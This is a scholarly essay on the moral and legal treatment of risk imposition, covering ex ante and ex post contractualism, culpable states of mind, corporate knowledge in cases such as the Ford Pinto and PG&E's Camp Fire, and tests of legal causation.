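Contractualists disagree about how strong a person's complaint is when they will probably be unharmed. The *ex ante* version of contractualism, which Aaron James, Johann Frick and Rahul Kumar defend, judges each person's complaint beforehand, by multiplying the harm by that person's chance of suffering it. The *ex post* version, which Sophia Reibetanz and Korbinian Rüger defend, among others, gives full weight to the complaint of whoever is expected to end up hurt, even though nobody knows yet who that will be. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen (2019) defends a modified *ex post* version and reports that Scanlon started with the *ex post* view and later endorsed the *ex ante* view.

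Ex ante, each resident has a complaint against the fault worth $3.65 a year. If residents pay for the repair equally, each also has a complaint against paying, worth $1 for the cheap repair or $5 for the expensive one. The company must therefore make the cheap repair and may skip the expensive one. The Carroll Towing formula gives the same result, because when a million people share the danger and the cost equally, comparing one person's share of each is the same as comparing the totals.

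Ex post, over a period long enough that a death is nearly certain, someone dies so that other people can each save $5 a year. No resident who pays for the repair has nearly as strong a complaint, so the company must make the repair. This would be true even if the repair cost $100 million a year, because each resident would pay only $100 a year.

Air travel can endanger people who never fly. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) describes a case, taken from earlier writers, in which parts occasionally fall off planes in flight. Ten million people live under the flight paths and never fly. Each has a one in a million chance of being severely injured by falling debris over a lifetime. On average ten of them will be hurt, and if the risks are independent, the chance that nobody will be is about 1 in 22,000. One of the injured is Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses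 his left arm while working in his field.

The ex ante version permits the flights. Before the accident, Jeb can complain only of a one in a million chance of losing an arm, and people run risks like that whenever they cycle to work, whereas a ban would certainly deprive would-be passengers of something valuable. On the ex post version, the flights are wrong unless something is done for the victims, because it is overwhelmingly likely that someone will be in Jeb's position, and losing an arm is a much heavier burden than having to take a train.

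### Dividing a death among many people

The ex ante version can give a death almost no weight if the risk of it is spread across enough people. Suikkanen retells a case from Reibetanz in which a hundred labourers are about to start work in a field with an unexploded mine, and one of them will certainly hit it. Only you can remove the mine, but you are weak and the weather is bad, so you would catch pneumonia. The injury from the mine would be ten times as bad as the pneumonia.

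Each labourer has a 1% chance of the injury, so each has a complaint only a tenth as strong as yours. On the ex ante version of contractualism, you may therefore stay in bed. Under the Carroll Towing formula, you would have to go out and remove the mine, because the expected harm from it is ten times the burden of removing it. Contractualists reject cost-benefit analysis because it protects individuals too little, but in this case the ex ante version protects the labourers less than cost-benefit analysis does.

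The same thing can happen with the water company. Suppose a thousand shareholders, rather than the residents, must pay for the $1 million repair. Each loses $1,000 a year, while each resident's complaint is still worth $3.65. If only the size of each person's burden matters, the company may refuse a repair that would prevent $3.65 million in expected losses. A contractualist could answer that shareholders have no legitimate complaint about paying to stop a danger created by their own business. That seems right, but the answer depends on who created the danger, and discounting complaints by their probability does not explain why that matters.

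Reibetanz thinks the mistake is to discount the victim's complaint at all. Everyone knows that one labourer will be maimed, and not knowing which one is no reason to treat his injury as a hundredth of an injury.

Frick replies with a case about vaccines. A million children will die of a virus unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first saves them all but leaves each with one paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of surviving unharmed, but if it fails, the child dies. Most people would choose the second, even though about a thousand children will probably die. Frick then supposes that only one child, Clara, needs a vaccine. The second is clearly the better gamble for her, and if it failed, she could not complain that someone had chosen badly. He finds it strange that the same gamble should become unjustifiable to each child merely because many other children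 take it too.

This argument is powerful when everyone gains from the gamble. It hardly applies to Jeb, because flying is a bad gamble for him even considered alone, since he bears a risk and gets nothing in return. Endörfer makes the related point that one cannot split cases like Jeb's into individual gambles with the same risks for everyone, the way Frick splits the vaccine case.

Scanlon originally worried about rules that are in everyone's interest only beforehand. For example, a rule might select a few people at random for painful and dangerous medical experiments against their will. Each person would have a tiny chance of being selected and could expect to benefit from the discoveries. Frick blocks such rules by also requiring that each stage of a policy be justifiable to each person at the time. The experiments fail this test because the people selected can refuse once chosen.

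The test gives the right result for the experiments, but the company's daily operation passes it because no one at the plant has to do anything to a known victim at any stage. The water has already left the works by the time a particular resident is in danger.

#### Victims who are already fixed

Steuwer tries to repair the ex ante version by changing whose chances count. He uses a series of cases, most of them from the philosopher Michael Otsuka. A comet is carrying a pathogen that will kill millions. The government can stop the comet in a way that makes Bob Johnson, a man in Florida, lose his leg, or in a way that exposes 40 million Californians to a 1 in 40 million risk of death each. The expected number of deaths in California stays at one from case to case, but how people might die varies.

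| Case | What happens in California | Chance of at least one death | Usual ex ante view | Steuwer's view | Ex post view, with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | Dust kills the one person with a certain genetic predisposition | 100% | Spare Bob | Spare the Californian | Spare the Californian |
| Wheel | A truly random roulette wheel picks one person to die | 100% | Spare Bob | Spare Bob | Spare the Californian |
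| Guns | Each person faces a separate, truly random gun | 63% | Spare Bob | Spare Bob | Spare the Californians |
| Gas | A gas very probably does nothing, but might kill everyone | 1 in 40 million | Spare Bob | Spare Bob | Spare Bob |

In the dust case, one particular Californian is already certain to die if the government chooses California, whatever odds the government assigns to each person. Steuwer argues that contractualism is about whether an act could be justified to each person, so the government's failure to identify someone should not weaken that person's complaint. In the wheel case, no particular person is yet certain to die, so there is no such person to justify the act to.

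This resolves the mine case, provided that the labourers' routes already determine who will step on the mine. But it would make the water company's duty depend on facts it may be unable to discover, because its records would look the same in two cases. In the first, a release always kills the one resident with a rare kidney disorder. That resident has a 31% chance of dying from the water this year and can demand the $5 million repair. In the second, each release kills a resident truly at random, so nobody's chance of dying is worse than 1 in 2.7 million and nobody can demand the repair.

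### How much the ex post version forbids

Under the ex post version, the unlucky person's complaint counts in all these cases except the gas. But in a large enough population, almost every useful activity eventually kills someone. Flying, building bridges and driving would all be wrong if one foreseeable death outweighed any number of smaller benefits. In Frick's case, the ex post version seems to favour the vaccine that paralyses a leg of every child, because death is worse than paralysis.

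Endörfer thinks critics exaggerate the problem. In his view, a complaint has full weight only if the harm is foreseeable, so a tiny risk to a few people is not treated like a certain death. But his two definitions of "foreseeable" do not match. One requires that each of n people face a risk of roughly 1/n, and the other that the chance of at least one victim be close to 1. A risk of 1/n to each person gives only about a 63% chance of at least one victim, as with the chemical tipped into the river. A sharp threshold would also make the water company's duties depend, again, on how far ahead the board looks.

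Steuwer, though not an ex post contractualist himself, suggests a better approach for those who are. He points out that a tiny chance of nobody being hurt should not make a large difference. A coin toss that would otherwise injure one of two people hardly becomes acceptable because the coin might land on its edge and injure neither. Ex post contractualists can instead discount the complaint of whoever turns out to be worst off by the chance that this person is not harmed. For the water company in a single year, the discounted complaint is a 31% chance of death. This still far outweighs a $5 charge, so the company has to make the repair even before a death is nearly certain.

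But the gas case shows a problem with this approach. Imagine a different fault that has a 1 in 2.7 million chance each year of poisoning the entire city. The expected number of deaths is the same 0.365, and so is each resident's risk. Since everyone would live or die together, the worst-off resident has only a 1 in 2.7 million chance of dying, and the complaint nearly vanishes. The company would then have to pay $5 million to remove a fault that kills one resident every few years, but not one that might kill a million at once, and few people would want it to reason that way.

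Endörfer also replies that if victims receive enough compensation, their burden may no longer outweigh the passengers'. That could settle the matter for Jeb's arm, but it cannot work for a death. Another reply is that deaths can be outweighed by other deaths. Suppose that speeding ambulances are expected to kill one person, and that two patients would die if ambulances obeyed the traffic rules. The strongest complaints on each side are equal, and the second patient breaks the tie. Likewise, the company could keep its faulty stage running if shutting it down would leave dirtier water that killed more people. Contractualists disagree about whether such tie-breaking is legitimate, since it counts how many people are affected, but this is a much more limited use of numbers than adding up $5 savings.

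Endörfer accepts that if falling debris killed Jeb, and a ban on flying would impose no comparable burden on anyone, flying would be wrong without some special justification. He suggests that perhaps planes should not fly over residential areas, and that speed limits almost certain to cause deaths need rethinking. Moving a flight path is often a reasonable request. A general ban on activities nearly certain to kill someone would be much harder to live with and would extend well beyond aviation.

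Suikkanen tries to avoid these results by letting people complain about both the harm they suffer and the risk they lived under. A child given the first vaccine was certain to end up with a paralysed leg, while an unlucky child given the second dies but had only a small risk of dying. If the complaint about risk carries enough weight, the first child's total complaint can be stronger, and the second vaccine should then be chosen.

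The difficulty is choosing the weights. Suikkanen allows different versions of his view to weigh risks differently, so some version will fit whatever the right answers are. The theory can therefore be made to agree with people's judgments, but it gives the water company no new answer. The first child's complaint also seems to count the same paralysis twice, once as a harm and again as the certainty of that harm.

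*Contractualism and risk imposition* (Lenman, 2008) considers another approach, which gives moral weight to the aims a person's conduct is consistent with, whatever that person intends. A pilot who has had the plane properly inspected is acting consistently with an aim of hurting nobody below. A company that leaves a lethal fault in place to save a dollar per customer is not acting consistently with that aim, even if its directors hope that nobody dies. This also helps explain why a known fault seems worse than the remaining danger of a well-run plant, even when the odds of harm are the same.

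None of these theories excuses the company from making the $1 million repair if the residents share its cost. Even Kumar, who defends the ex ante version, would permit flying only with proper care. The theories differ on the $5 million repair, but who keeps the savings seems to matter more here than the choice between ex ante and ex post. Residents who know about the fault and get the $5 themselves have accepted a gamble that many sensible people would take. If the company hides the fault and pays the $5 million to its shareholders, the residents, like Jeb, bear a risk and get nothing in return. The Carroll Towing formula gives the same answer in both situations, which is a good reason not to treat it as a complete moral test.

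## What the deployer knew

The water company knew about its fault, but how badly it acted depends on exactly what it knew. Criminal lawyers grade killings mainly by state of mind. Knowingly killing someone is normally murder, while causing a death by taking a bad risk is usually a lesser crime. The company knew that it would very probably kill somebody, yet most people would hesitate to call its directors murderers.

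### Four states of mind

Section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code* ranks four states of mind from most to least culpable. The table applies them to drivers who kill someone.

| State of mind | Test when the result is a death | Driving example | Usual offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Death is the person's conscious aim | A man steers at his rival in order to kill him | Murder |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that death is practically certain | A robber escapes down an alley, aware that the man in front of him cannot get out of the way | Murder |
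| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | A driver overtakes on a blind bend to save a minute, aware that something may be coming | Manslaughter |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk but is not | A driver types a long message at high speed and never thinks about the danger | Negligent homicide |

Recklessness and negligence both require a gross departure from proper conduct, so a moment's inattention is not enough. A reckless killing can count as murder if the circumstances show extreme indifference to the value of human life.

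A jury deciding whether a risk was substantial needs to know which facts to count. Johnson (2011), in *Knowledge, Risk, and Wrongdoing*, points out that counting every fact would put the probability of any past death at 1, because it happened. Counting what a reasonable person would have known is not much better, since it isn't obvious how much a reasonable person knows about, say, a rare breed of fighting dog. Johnson instead relies on the Code's wording, under which juries assess the risk from the circumstances "known to" the defendant. Elsewhere the drafters wrote of circumstances as the defendant "believes them to be", so they apparently meant something different by "known to".

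A belief has to be true and justified to count as knowledge, and facts a person is unaware of do not count either. If an engineer at the water company wrongly thinks that a later filter catches the releases, his mistake does not reduce the risk, although it may make him less culpable for taking it.

Johnson's rule works less well for a manager who never opens the inspection reports, because he knows very little. Another provision of the Code partly covers him, since it treats someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists as knowing it, unless he actually believes that it does not exist. A manager therefore gains nothing by leaving a report sealed because he suspects what is in it. One who is merely lazy might still be judged less harshly than a diligent colleague, which is a reason to keep counting what reasonable inquiry would have revealed, at least when assessing blame.

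### Why a 97% chance of killing is not a knowing killing

The water company has a 97% chance of killing at least one resident over ten years, and a 99.93% chance over twenty. Its lawyers might argue that 97% falls short of practical certainty. But if the company's conduct is "running the faulty stage for twenty years", it knows that its conduct is practically certain to kill, and the Code's definition seems to make it a murderer.

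By the same reasoning, many other people would be guilty of knowingly causing harm. A surgeon who performs a thousand operations, each with a 1% chance of killing the patient, is over 99.99% certain to lose at least one patient. Yet nobody thinks that performing so many operations makes her a knowing killer.

Kenneth Simons discusses this puzzle in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). The surgeon has *statistical knowledge*, which means she knows that her activity will very probably harm someone, but not whom or when. She would have *individualized knowledge* if she knew that a particular act would very probably harm a particular person. Simons compares three builders of a tunnel. The first takes every reasonable precaution but knows from experience that a project of this size will probably kill some workers. The second does the same work with less care than he should. The third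 finds a worker trapped under the spot where a heavy fitting has to go, and lowers the fitting anyway, knowing it will kill him.

The careful builder has done nothing wrong if the tunnel is worth building. The less careful builder is negligent, or reckless if he realised how dangerous his shortcuts were. Only the builder who lowers the fitting kills knowingly. The number of expected deaths does not explain the difference, because the careful builder might expect three deaths on a long project, while the builder who lowers the fitting expects one.

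Simons relies on the principles that neither repeating an act nor enlarging an activity by itself raises a person's culpability to a higher level. If one operation is justified, a thousand similar operations are justified too, even though a death somewhere in the series is practically certain. Likewise, if a builder may dig one tunnel, a larger firm may dig twenty. Otherwise the law would blame a national hospital chain for killing patients but not a village clinic with the same death rate.

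Repetition can still matter. A man who drives home drunk every night for ten years has done far more wrong than a man who did it once, but his thousands of reckless acts do not add up to one murder. Under the two principles, the water company's state of mind no longer depends on how often its board meets, which is a welcome result. A single decision to run the stage for ten years is no more a knowing killing than 3,650 daily decisions.

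But suppose a man fires at his neighbour 3,650 times from a great distance, and each shot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing her. Like the company, he has a 97% chance of killing someone. It would be absurd to say that he only took a small risk many times. He seems to differ from the company in that all his risks fall on the same woman, whereas ten years of the company's risks leave each resident with a 1 in 274,000 chance of death.

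### Concentrated risks and statistical people

Simons has a further principle that fits this case: highly concentrated risks are specially hard to justify. He compares imposing a 90% risk of death on each of ten people with imposing a 0.9% risk on each of a thousand. The expected number of deaths is the same:

10 × 0.90 = 1,000 × 0.009 = 9

If the risks are independent, someone is practically certain to die in each case. The chance of at least one death among the thousand is about 99.99%. So neither expected harm nor the Code's test of practical certainty distinguishes the two cases, but imposing the 90% risk seems much worse.

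One reason is that a sensible person might accept a 0.9% risk of death for a large enough benefit, such as an operation that restores her sight. Hardly anyone would accept a 90% risk unless they were already dying. Anyone who imposes a 90% risk also does so expecting almost everyone affected to die. This reasoning is close to the ex ante contractualist's and has the same weakness when a risk is spread over many people.

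A terrorist's time bomb shows how serious that weakness is. He hides the bomb in a station and sets it for noon on Friday. Suppose that killing is not his purpose. He wants only to destroy the building and would be glad if it were empty, but he knows it won't be. Half a million people use the station and he expects five of them to die, so each has a 1 in 100,000 chance beforehand of being killed. This risk is much less concentrated than the 0.9% risk, and he cannot name any victim, but he plainly kills knowingly.

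Perhaps we should measure concentration at noon on Friday, when the few people near the bomb face almost certain death. American civil law takes a similar approach. A comment in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of accident law, limits knowing harm to cases where the defendant is substantially certain of injuring a particular victim, or someone in a small group within a limited area. The people in one station at noon might be such a group, but a city of a million is too large.

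But whoever drinks the contaminated glass also faces certain death at that moment, so if we measure the risk then, the water company again resembles the terrorist. The bomb, however, is sure to go off, whereas the water is 99.9% likely to be safe on any given day. The terrorist also has no acceptable reason for what he does, while supplying a city with water is very good, even if leaving the fault unrepaired is not. The concentration of risk matters, but it can't be the only thing that separates knowing killers from people who run dangerous activities.

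In *The Rights of Statistical People* (2000), the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling objects to the idea of a statistical victim. She argues that so-called statistical people are real people whose names nobody knows yet, and that a regulator who puts a price on a "statistical life" is deciding whether some of them will die.

She is right about the victims. A resident killed by the water loses as much as the worker under the fitting, and the family's loss is no smaller because the company could not have identified the victim beforehand. This is a good argument against counting such deaths for less when deciding what precautions to take. It is less relevant to blame, which depends partly on what a person was willing to do given what they knew. But a company can also choose not to find out who the victim will be. If each release always kills the one resident with a rare kidney disorder, and a cheap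 blood test would identify that person, a company that refuses to test should not be able to claim that it had only statistical knowledge.

Simons makes an exception for extremely unjustifiable risks. Someone who takes one may be as culpable as a knowing killer, even with only statistical knowledge. Suppose the water company could end the releases for $1,000 a year, a tenth of a cent per resident, and refused. Its refusal would show something close to contempt for the residents' lives. It is harder to say whether the risk is extremely unjustifiable when the repair costs $1 million. The company has no good reason to refuse, but nobody has drawn a sharp line between unjustifiable risks and extremely unjustifiable ones.

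### The Ford Pinto

Ford is the best-known example of a company accused of knowingly letting its customers die. Much of the popular story about the Pinto, a small car it sold in the 1970s, is wrong. In that story, Ford calculated that compensating burned customers would cost less than spending $11 a car to protect the fuel tank.

The main lawsuit began after a 1972 Pinto stalled on a freeway and burst into flames when another car hit it from behind. *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (Tamura, 1981), the California appeal court's judgment, recounts that the driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was permanently disfigured. The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and deter others. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million by ordering a new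 trial unless Grimshaw accepted the lower sum, and the appeal court upheld that decision. Newspapers still repeat the $125 million figure. The law firm Horvitz & Levy (2010) corrected a *Los Angeles Times* article that said the appeal court had ordered Ford to pay it.

Gary Schwartz showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that Ford prepared its famous memo for the federal road safety agency, which was considering a new rule on fuel leaks. The memo covered 12.5 million cars and light trucks from every manufacturer selling in the United States, not the Pinto's design in particular, and it dealt with fires after rollovers rather than rear-end collisions. Ford estimated that meeting the rule would cost $11 a vehicle, or about $137 million, and would prevent 180 deaths and 180 serious burns, along with some damage to vehicles. It valued these benefits at $49.5 million, using the agency's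 own figure of about $200,000 for each death.

Even academic critics of industry have repeated the popular version of the Pinto story. MacCoun's *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* refers to a cost-benefit analysis that led Ford to reject an $11 alteration to each car.

The appeal court found that Ford's own crash tests had shown the fuel tank to be vulnerable at low speeds, and that managers put off inexpensive improvements to save money. California law at the time allowed a jury to award punitive damages for conscious disregard of other people's safety. The court thought the evidence showed such disregard, which is much closer to recklessness than to knowing killing.

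In 1980, a criminal jury in Indiana acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over another Pinto crash, which had killed three teenage girls in the state in 1978. According to Epstein, a law professor who wrote about the case soon afterwards, local feeling ran so high that Ford got the trial moved some fifty miles, to Winamac. The acquittal does not contradict the California verdict, because the Indiana jury heard different evidence and had to apply the stricter criminal standard of proof.

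### Do juries punish companies for doing the sums?

Two verdicts in the late 1990s revived the question. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after a fire in a Chevrolet Malibu, partly because the company had analysed the costs and risks of burn injuries. A judge later reduced this to about $1.1 billion. The other case concerned Sergio Jimenez, a six-year-old who died when the rear door of a Chrysler minivan opened in a crash. A new latch would have cost $100,000 for tooling and 50 cents a vehicle. The jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages, but an appeal court later overturned the award.

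Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested whether cost-benefit analyses count against a company even when they are sound. He gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service a car accident case to read. A fault in a car's electrical system caused four burn deaths a year, and correcting it would have cost $16 million, or $400 a car. In some versions, the company had done no formal analysis. In others, it had compared the cost of a safer design with the value of the lives it would save, and had found the change too expensive. At $3 million per life, for example, the change would have been worth only $12 million.

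Participants were more likely to award punitive damages when the company had done the analysis. Awards were higher when the company put a higher value on life, perhaps because participants took the company's figure as a starting point and felt that the punishment should exceed it. Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, describes two further experiments. In one, the size of the awards varied with how the company presented its analysis. In the other, mock jurors were unable or unwilling to follow instructions meant to produce economically efficient awards. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi reports that state judges made fewer errors about risk than jurors and were less inclined to think that all risk is unacceptable.

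Viscusi blames a misleading comparison. A juror in the Jimenez case compares 50 cents with a boy's death, but the designer had to compare the cost of changing every van with a very small chance of a death in each. If juries punish companies for making the designer's comparison, companies will learn not to make it, or at least not to write it down, and their products may become more dangerous.

Simons, citing MacCoun, mentions hindsight bias as another explanation. People who know that an accident happened tend to overestimate how likely it was beforehand, so the company's low estimate looks dishonest or foolish. Hastie and Viscusi had earlier found this bias in judgments about a railway accident, although Lempert argued in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* that their work did not justify changing the role of juries. Hindsight bias also can't fully explain the later result. Participants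 knew about the deaths whether or not the company had done an analysis, so the bias should have affected both groups. To explain the difference between them, it would have to be stronger when there is a written estimate to disbelieve.

The jurors may instead have been making a moral judgment that Viscusi counts as an error. An analysis is evidence that the company thought about the deaths and went ahead, while a company without one might have failed to notice the risk. That difference separates recklessness from negligence, and it normally matters for punishment. Viscusi could answer that a risk worth taking is neither reckless nor negligent, whether or not the company noticed it. This is correct if the Carroll Towing formula settles which risks are worth taking, but Keating does not accept the formula for deaths, and many of the jurors may not have either.

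The experiments therefore don't show that jurors are irrational. Viscusi's worry about incentives is still reasonable, because a company should not be better off for refusing to estimate how many people it will kill. Courts could address this by treating a failure to investigate a serious danger as harshly as a decision to tolerate it.

### When risk-taking becomes manslaughter or murder

Criminal courts have convicted people who wanted nobody to die and had no particular victim in mind. On 28 November 1942, a fire at the Cocoanut Grove, a crowded Boston nightclub, killed nearly 500 people. It probably started when a young employee lit a match to see while he replaced a light bulb. Many customers died because emergency exits were locked or hard to find. The owner, Barnett Welansky, had been in hospital for almost two weeks, but the exits were as he normally kept them.

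A jury convicted Welansky of involuntary manslaughter, and the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the conviction in *Commonwealth v. Welansky* (1944). It was enough for prosecutors to show that he had disregarded his customers' safety in the event of a fire from any cause, even if he was not to blame for the fire itself. The court added that a man too heedless to notice a grave danger could still be guilty if an ordinary person would have noticed it. The *Model Penal Code* is more lenient here because it defines recklessness as requiring awareness of the risk.

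Welansky's position was much like the water company's. On most nights no fire would break out, and he could not have said who would die if one did. The court did not require that a fire be likely on any particular night, because the possible harm was so great and unlocking a door was so easy.

Murder generally requires more. In the Pennsylvania case *Commonwealth v. Malone* (1946), the 17-year-old defendant loaded one cartridge into a five-chamber revolver and suggested a game of "Russian poker" to his 13-year-old friend, William Long. He held the gun against Long's side and pulled the trigger three times. The gun fired on the third pull, and Long died two days later. Malone said he had not expected the gun to go off and had meant no harm.

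The Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld Malone's conviction for second-degree murder. Three trigger pulls on five chambers gave the bullet a 60% chance of firing, well short of practical certainty. But Malone aimed at one boy purely for amusement, so the risk was concentrated and extremely unjustifiable. On Johnson's approach, Malone's mistaken belief about where the cartridge was would not have lowered that 60% chance.

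Some courts require a high chance of death before they treat a risk-taker as a murderer. Johnson discusses Marjorie Knoller, whose two large dogs killed her neighbour in San Francisco. In California, murder of this kind requires conduct with a "high probability of causing death", along with disregard for human life. The probability of harm also mattered in his other example. Sharan Williams, a Texan mother, left her two children with her boyfriend, who often used candles because his house had no utilities, and the children died in a house fire. A jury found her reckless, but the state's highest criminal court ordered an acquittal.

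The water company has a 0.1% chance of killing somebody on any day and a 31% chance in a year. A prosecutor would have trouble calling the daily figure a high probability of death, and Simons's principles are a reason not to reach a high probability by adding up the years. If the company refuses the $1 million repair, manslaughter fits its conduct much better than murder, assuming the prosecutor can prove a death.

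### What a company knows

Welansky ran his own club, so the court could look at what one man had done and should have realised. In a large company, the person who inspects the equipment, the person who sets the budget and the person who understands the danger may never meet.

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), California's largest electricity company, is a clear recent example. On 8 November 2018, a worn metal hook broke on one of its transmission towers. The live cable it held came loose and started the Camp Fire, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise and killed 85 people. In June 2020, the company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully starting a fire. Prosecutors left out one death, which they regarded as a suicide. Because a company can't go to prison, the penalty was a fine, and California's cap on the amount for each count limited it to about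 $3.5 million.

According to the Butte County District Attorney's *Camp Fire Public Report* (2020), PG&E bought the line in 1930, when it was about ten years old, and never replaced many of its original parts. The company's laboratory examined worn hooks from the line in 1987. A storm knocked down five of the line's towers in 2012, and a 2014 internal email described further failures as likely. Yet state investigators found no record that anyone had climbed the tower where the fire started to inspect it closely since at least 2001.

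PG&E did not know that this hook was about to break, and it had no estimate as precise as the water company's 1 in 1,000, partly because it had not looked. Involuntary manslaughter in California requires only criminal negligence, so the company could be guilty even if no one there expected a death.

No individual went on trial. The District Attorney, Mike Ramsey, said he could not prove beyond reasonable doubt that any one employee had known enough, and acted badly enough, to be guilty of a crime. Many people had been responsible for the line over several decades. One person might have known that hooks wore out, while another cut back inspections without knowing about the wear.

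Some American courts decide what a company knew by adding its employees' knowledge together. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a bank that had failed to report large cash withdrawals. The jury could treat the bank as knowing everything its employees knew between them, even if no single employee understood the whole situation. This stops a company from escaping liability by dividing up its work, but it can also attribute to the company a state of mind that nobody in it had. In 2010, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to accept the method as proof that a contractor had knowingly defrauded the government.

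For most serious crimes, the *Model Penal Code* holds a corporation guilty only if its board, or a manager senior enough to represent its policy, authorised the offence or recklessly tolerated it. English courts used to require something similar for manslaughter, which made large companies very hard to convict. After the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987 and 193 people died, the prosecution of its operator failed because the evidence did not show that any one senior person was guilty. Parliament changed the law in 2007. An organisation now commits corporate manslaughter if its gross failure of care causes a death and the way senior managers ran its activities was a substantial part of that failure.

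The water company would find it harder than PG&E to argue that its knowledge was divided among different people, because its board knows the release rate and has decided to keep the stage running. If instead only the engineers knew the rate and only the board knew what a repair would cost, combining their knowledge would show that the company had enough information to recognize the risk as unjustifiable, but not that any director or engineer had recognized it. Convicting one of them would require evidence about that person, such as a warning that a director read and ignored.

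## Direct causes, raised probabilities and one act among many

A director who reads a warning and ignores it may be reckless, but her recklessness doesn't show that the company killed anyone. Showing that means tracing a death back to the faulty stage, through an illness that also has other causes, miles of pipe and a chance release. English lawyers once sorted injuries by whether the defendant had caused them directly.

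The best-known case is *Scott v Shepherd* (1773). Shepherd threw a lighted squib, a small firework, into the crowded market house at Milborne Port in Somerset. It landed on Yates's gingerbread stall. A bystander, Willis, grabbed it and threw it across the market to protect himself and Yates. It fell among the goods of another trader, Ryal, who threw it on again. It hit Scott in the face just as it exploded, and he lost an eye.

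He sued Shepherd in trespass, the form of action for direct injuries. Indirect or "consequential" injuries needed a different claim, called an action on the case. Lawyers explained the difference with the example of a log thrown into the road. A man hit by the flying log could sue in trespass, but a man who tripped over it later had to bring an action on the case.

The majority found for Scott. Chief Justice De Grey treated everything up to the explosion as a continuation of the first throw. William Blackstone dissented because the squib had come to rest on Yates's stall, and Willis and Ryal had then given it new motion. He asked whether a shopkeeper could sue a man in trespass for tossing a football into the street if a hundred people kicked it about before it broke the shop's window. Blackstone still thought Scott could probably have won an action on the case against Shepherd.

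The water company's fault is more like the log lying in the road than the log in flight. In 1773 that difference would have determined which claim a poisoned resident should bring, but it would have indicated very little about how badly the company had behaved.

### Why directness stopped being the test

The old distinction between trespass and case lost its force in England with the Court of Appeal's decision in *Letang v Cooper* (1964). Mrs Letang was sunbathing on the grass of a hotel car park when Mr Cooper, who had not seen her, drove over her legs. She sued more than three years later, too late for a negligence claim, but argued that she had six years to sue in trespass. Lord Denning called the line between trespass and case obsolete. He said that liability now depended on whether the defendant had injured someone intentionally or unintentionally, and that an unintentional injury required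 proof of carelessness. Her claim therefore failed. According to the legal scholar Fridman, courts in Canada and some other Commonwealth countries largely kept the older distinction.

Courts also used directness to limit how much a careless person had to pay for. In the *Polemis* case of 1921, stevedores let a board fall into a ship's hold. It struck a spark that lit petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. Nobody could have expected a falling board to cause a spark, but the Court of Appeal made the charterers pay for the ship because the fire was a direct result of the carelessness.

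The Privy Council's *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961) rejected that rule and made reasonable foreseeability the test. This was the first case about the oil fire in Sydney Harbour, and the trial judge had found that the defendant, which had chartered the ship, could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. Viscount Simonds thought it unjust that a trivial slip should make someone liable for every direct consequence, however grave and unforeseeable. He wrote that "after the event even a fool is wise", and people who call the oil the obvious cause of the fire are speaking with hindsight.

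It added that a careless person should not escape liability merely because the damage was indirect, if he could have foreseen the events that led to it. The water company foresees the kind of deaths that occur, so the length of the pipes is no defence. But foreseeability determines which of the harms a person caused they must answer for (the *scope of liability*), not whether they caused them.

### But for the fault

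Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's wrongful conduct. If it would not have, the conduct is a *but-for cause*.

A Louisiana case reprinted in Open Casebook's *Cause-in-Fact* shows how the test works. In 1959, a freight train approached a crossing at 37 miles an hour, in a town where the railway's own limit was 25. A warehouse hid the road from the crew, who were at most about 60 feet from the crossing when a car came out from behind the building. The collision killed Tanner Perkins, a passenger in the car. The train needed 1,250 feet to stop, and it could not have stopped in time even at 25 miles an hour. Perkins's widow could not show that the car would have cleared the crossing if the train had kept to the limit. The state's highest court held that the speeding, though negligent, had not caused the death.

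At 60 feet, the lower speed would have given the car roughly half a second more. But if the train had kept to the limit all the way through town, it would have reached the crossing later, and the car might have been gone. The court avoided this issue by starting its comparison when the crew first saw the car. That seems sensible, since driving slowly could just as easily have brought the train to the crossing at the wrong moment for somebody else. Still, the answer to a but-for question depends on what one imagines in place of the wrongful conduct. The water company could claim to have saved almost everyone if the comparison were a city with no treated water, but the natural comparison is a repaired stage.

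The but-for test fails when a harm has two sufficient causes. Suppose two careless campers start separate fires, which merge and burn down a farmhouse. Either fire alone would have destroyed the house, so neither is a but-for cause, and by this test the destruction seems to have no cause.

The usual replacement is the NESS test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed in 1985. As *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* explains, Wright built on a largely identical test by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, and on the work of the philosopher J. L. Mackie. Under the NESS test, a cause is a **n**ecessary **e**lement of a **s**ufficient **s**et. This means that some set of conditions that actually existed was enough to produce the outcome, but would not have been enough without the cause.

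The first fire, the dry grass, the wind blowing towards the house and the absence of anyone to put the flames out were together enough to burn the house down, even without the second fire. The other three conditions would not have been enough without the first fire. So the first fire was a cause, and the same reasoning applies to the second.

The test also distinguishes a cause from an event that came too late to be one. If the first fire destroys the house at noon and the second reaches the ruins at one, any set of conditions sufficient for the second fire to destroy the house must include the house still standing at one. The house was already gone by then, so the second fire did not cause its destruction.

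Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, report that most scholars consider Wright's analysis an improvement on Hart and Honoré's. But using it requires already understanding which conditions are "enough to produce" an outcome, so it is better for sorting out awkward cases than for defining causation for someone who has no idea what it is.

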